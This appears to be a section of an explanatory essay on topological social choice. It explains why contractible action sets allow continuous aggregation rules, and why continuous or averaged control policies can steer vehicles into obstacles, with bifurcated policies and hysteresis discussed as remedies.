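### Shapes that allow a rule

A set is *contractible* if it can shrink continuously to a single point without leaving itself. A disc is contractible, but a ring is not. Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal proved in 1983 that, for a wide class of connected sets, a rule with all three properties exists for every number of actors exactly when the set is contractible. Weinberger (2001), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, strengthened one direction by showing that a connected set with a finite description must be contractible if such a rule exists for even one group size above 1.

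If X is convex, the mean meets all three demands, but a contractible set need not be convex. Suppose the balloon is so close to the ground that the drone can pass only along the arc from 9 o'clock through 12 to 3 o'clock. Averaging the angles along this arc works. If one actor outputs left and the other outputs right, the drone passes above the balloon, whereas averaging their positions would send it into the balloon.

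Lauwers describes a general construction that averages the proposals in the smallest convex set containing X, then moves the average back into X with a continuous map that leaves every point of X unchanged. Such a map exists for the arc but not for the full circle. Heal interprets contractibility as a limited agreement among the voters. In the drone example, all the actors agree never to pass below the obstacle.

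Requiring a quantity to have an exact value often creates a hole in the set of allowed actions. If a ground robot must drive at exactly 1 metre per second, its possible velocities form a circle, and no rule meets all three demands. If it may drive at any speed up to 1 metre per second, the velocities form a disc and the mean works, though the robot may then stand still. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites (2017), in *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints*, prove that a bounded set defined by smooth equations usually allows no rule. The main exception is when an equation fixes a quantity at its maximum or minimum. For example, fixing the height on a round hill at halfway up gives a ring of points, but fixing it at the maximum gives only the summit.

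The car's safe steering values form two separate intervals, from −1 to −0.3 and from +0.3 to +1. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites quote a version of the theorem that covers this case and requires each piece to be contractible. They also give a rule for a finite set of actions, which numbers the actions in advance and executes the highest-numbered proposal.

When the pieces are convex, a more useful rule is the hybrid from the section on voting, with each piece as a cluster and a fixed order for breaking ties. It is easy to check that this rule satisfies anonymity and unanimity. It is also continuous, because a small change to a safe proposal cannot move it to the other piece, so the vote stays the same and only the average changes.

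This continuity gives limited protection. If actor 3 switches from −0.45 to +0.45, the car's steering jumps from −0.517 to +0.50. The rule still counts as continuous only because the actor's proposal jumped first. If proposals may also take values inside the pit, even this limited continuity is impossible. Suppose all five actors move together from −0.5 to +0.5. A continuous rule that returns their shared value at both ends must return 0 at some point in between.

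A similar obstruction arises when actors rank separate options. Suppose they rank left, right and brake, with ties allowed. Excluding the ranking in which all three tie, there are 12 possible rankings, and they form a ring. Each move round the ring turns a strict preference between two options into a tie, or that tie into the opposite preference.

Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, replaces continuity with a condition suited to rankings. If actors turn some strict preferences into ties, the group's ranking may change only in the same way. Fang proves that an anonymous and unanimous rule with this property can exist only if each connected part of the set of allowed rankings is contractible. The full ring is not contractible, so it allows no such rule. Single-peaked rankings meet the requirement, and Fang constructs such a rule for them with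 three options. It is not yet known whether contractibility is always enough for rankings.

### A single policy has to jump too

The same problem can occur without an ensemble. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, so a policy's steering changes without jumps as the car's position changes. If the policy steers at −0.5 from a start left of centre and at +0.5 from a start right of centre, it must steer at 0 from some start in between.

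Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this argument to whole journeys, during which the policy can correct its course. They assume that the vehicle's motion depends continuously on its state and controls, and that it must reach a goal region within a fixed time. They prove two results:

- If the best plan passes on the left from some starts and on the right from others within one connected range, no continuous policy can follow it. A continuous policy may still be safe if it always passes on the same side, but some journeys then become longer.
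- If the possible starts surround the obstacle and the goal region has no hole, no continuous policy is safe from every start.

To see why the second result holds, imagine a closed ring of robots around a pillar, all following the same continuous policy to the same charging dock. Neighbouring robots stay close together, so the ring never breaks. When all the robots have arrived, the ring lies inside the dock, where it can shrink to a point. But a ring around a pillar cannot shrink to a point without crossing the pillar, so at least one robot must have hit it.

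Zou and colleagues therefore train a *bifurcated* policy, whose action can jump from one value to another. Like Bishop's mixture density networks, it outputs a mixture of normal distributions, in this case two, and the vehicle executes the mean of the more probable one. A limit on how steeply the network's outputs can change discourages it from approximating the jump with a steep but continuous function. The training loss combines the reverse and forward Kullback–Leibler divergences. The forward divergence helps the policy find both modes, and its weight falls from 1 to 0 during training.

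They tested the method, MUPO, on two simulated driving tasks. In one, the car had to steer round a stationary obstacle. In the other, a vehicle approached from the left, and the car had to speed up and go first or slow down and yield. They compared MUPO with two methods that learn continuous policies. The better of these, DSAC, earned about as much reward as MUPO and appeared safe when the starting positions were random.

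Zou and colleagues started the car 1 cm left of the centre line, exactly on it and 1 cm right of it. MUPO switched sides abruptly and avoided the obstacle, while the continuous policy interpolated between left and right and violated the safety constraint. The dangerous starting positions lay in a strip less than a centimetre wide.

Random tests can easily miss such a strip. If starts are spread evenly over 3 metres and the strip is 1 cm wide, there is a 72% chance that 100 random starts all miss it.

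They also ran a wheeled robot at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. With the bifurcated policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. The experiment shows that the failure can happen on real hardware, but it does not measure how often.

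Averaging several bifurcated policies can bring back the unsafe actions that bifurcation removes. Suppose many policies switch from −0.5 to +0.5 at positions spread evenly over a 10 cm strip. Their mean rises from −0.5 to +0.5 across that strip and lies in the pit for the middle 6 cm. Each policy is safe at every position, but the ensemble is unsafe over a wider strip than the single continuous policy in Zou and colleagues' simulation.

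### Whether continuity is worth demanding

Lauwers calls requiring continuity controversial. The usual argument for it is that small errors in reporting or observing preferences should not greatly change the outcome. That argument has little force when voters choose between distinct candidates, but more when they choose from a continuous range. Baigent also questions the justification in *Topological theories of social choice* (2010), since all the field's main impossibility results depend on continuity.

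In control, sensor noise can make a policy alternate between left and right near the point where it changes sides, as the section on training losses described. Engineers call this *chattering*, and it also wears out motors. Suppose the policy changes sides at the centre and the measured position has an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The policy steers right 2.3% of the time when the car is 2 cm left of centre, and half the time when it is at the exact centre.

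A continuous policy has no jump, but it still steers the car into the pit from some positions. Its steering has to change by 0.6 to get from −0.3 to +0.3. If the steering may change by at most 0.1 per centimetre of position, the strip from which the car steers into the pit is at least 6 cm wide. The designer can narrow this strip only by letting the steering change faster with position, which makes the policy more sensitive to noise. With a limit of 1 per centimetre, the strip can be as narrow as 0.6 cm, but a 1 mm error in the measured position can change the steering by 0.1.

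A better compromise is for the car to remember which side it chose and switch only when its measured position is more than 3 cm past the centre on the other side. At the exact centre, noise then causes a switch in about 0.13% of decisions instead of 50%. The executed action still jumps when the car switches, but it depends on past decisions as well as the current position. Like other ways of keeping to a plan, this makes the car react more slowly.

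Even a deliberate switch takes time, because a real steering wheel cannot turn instantly. Suppose the wheel needs one second to turn from −0.5 to +0.5. It spends 0.6 seconds in the pit's range, and a car at 10 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time. This is harmless 100 metres from the obstacle but not 5 metres from it. A controller can therefore let the car change sides freely at a distance and require stronger evidence for a switch as the car gets closer.
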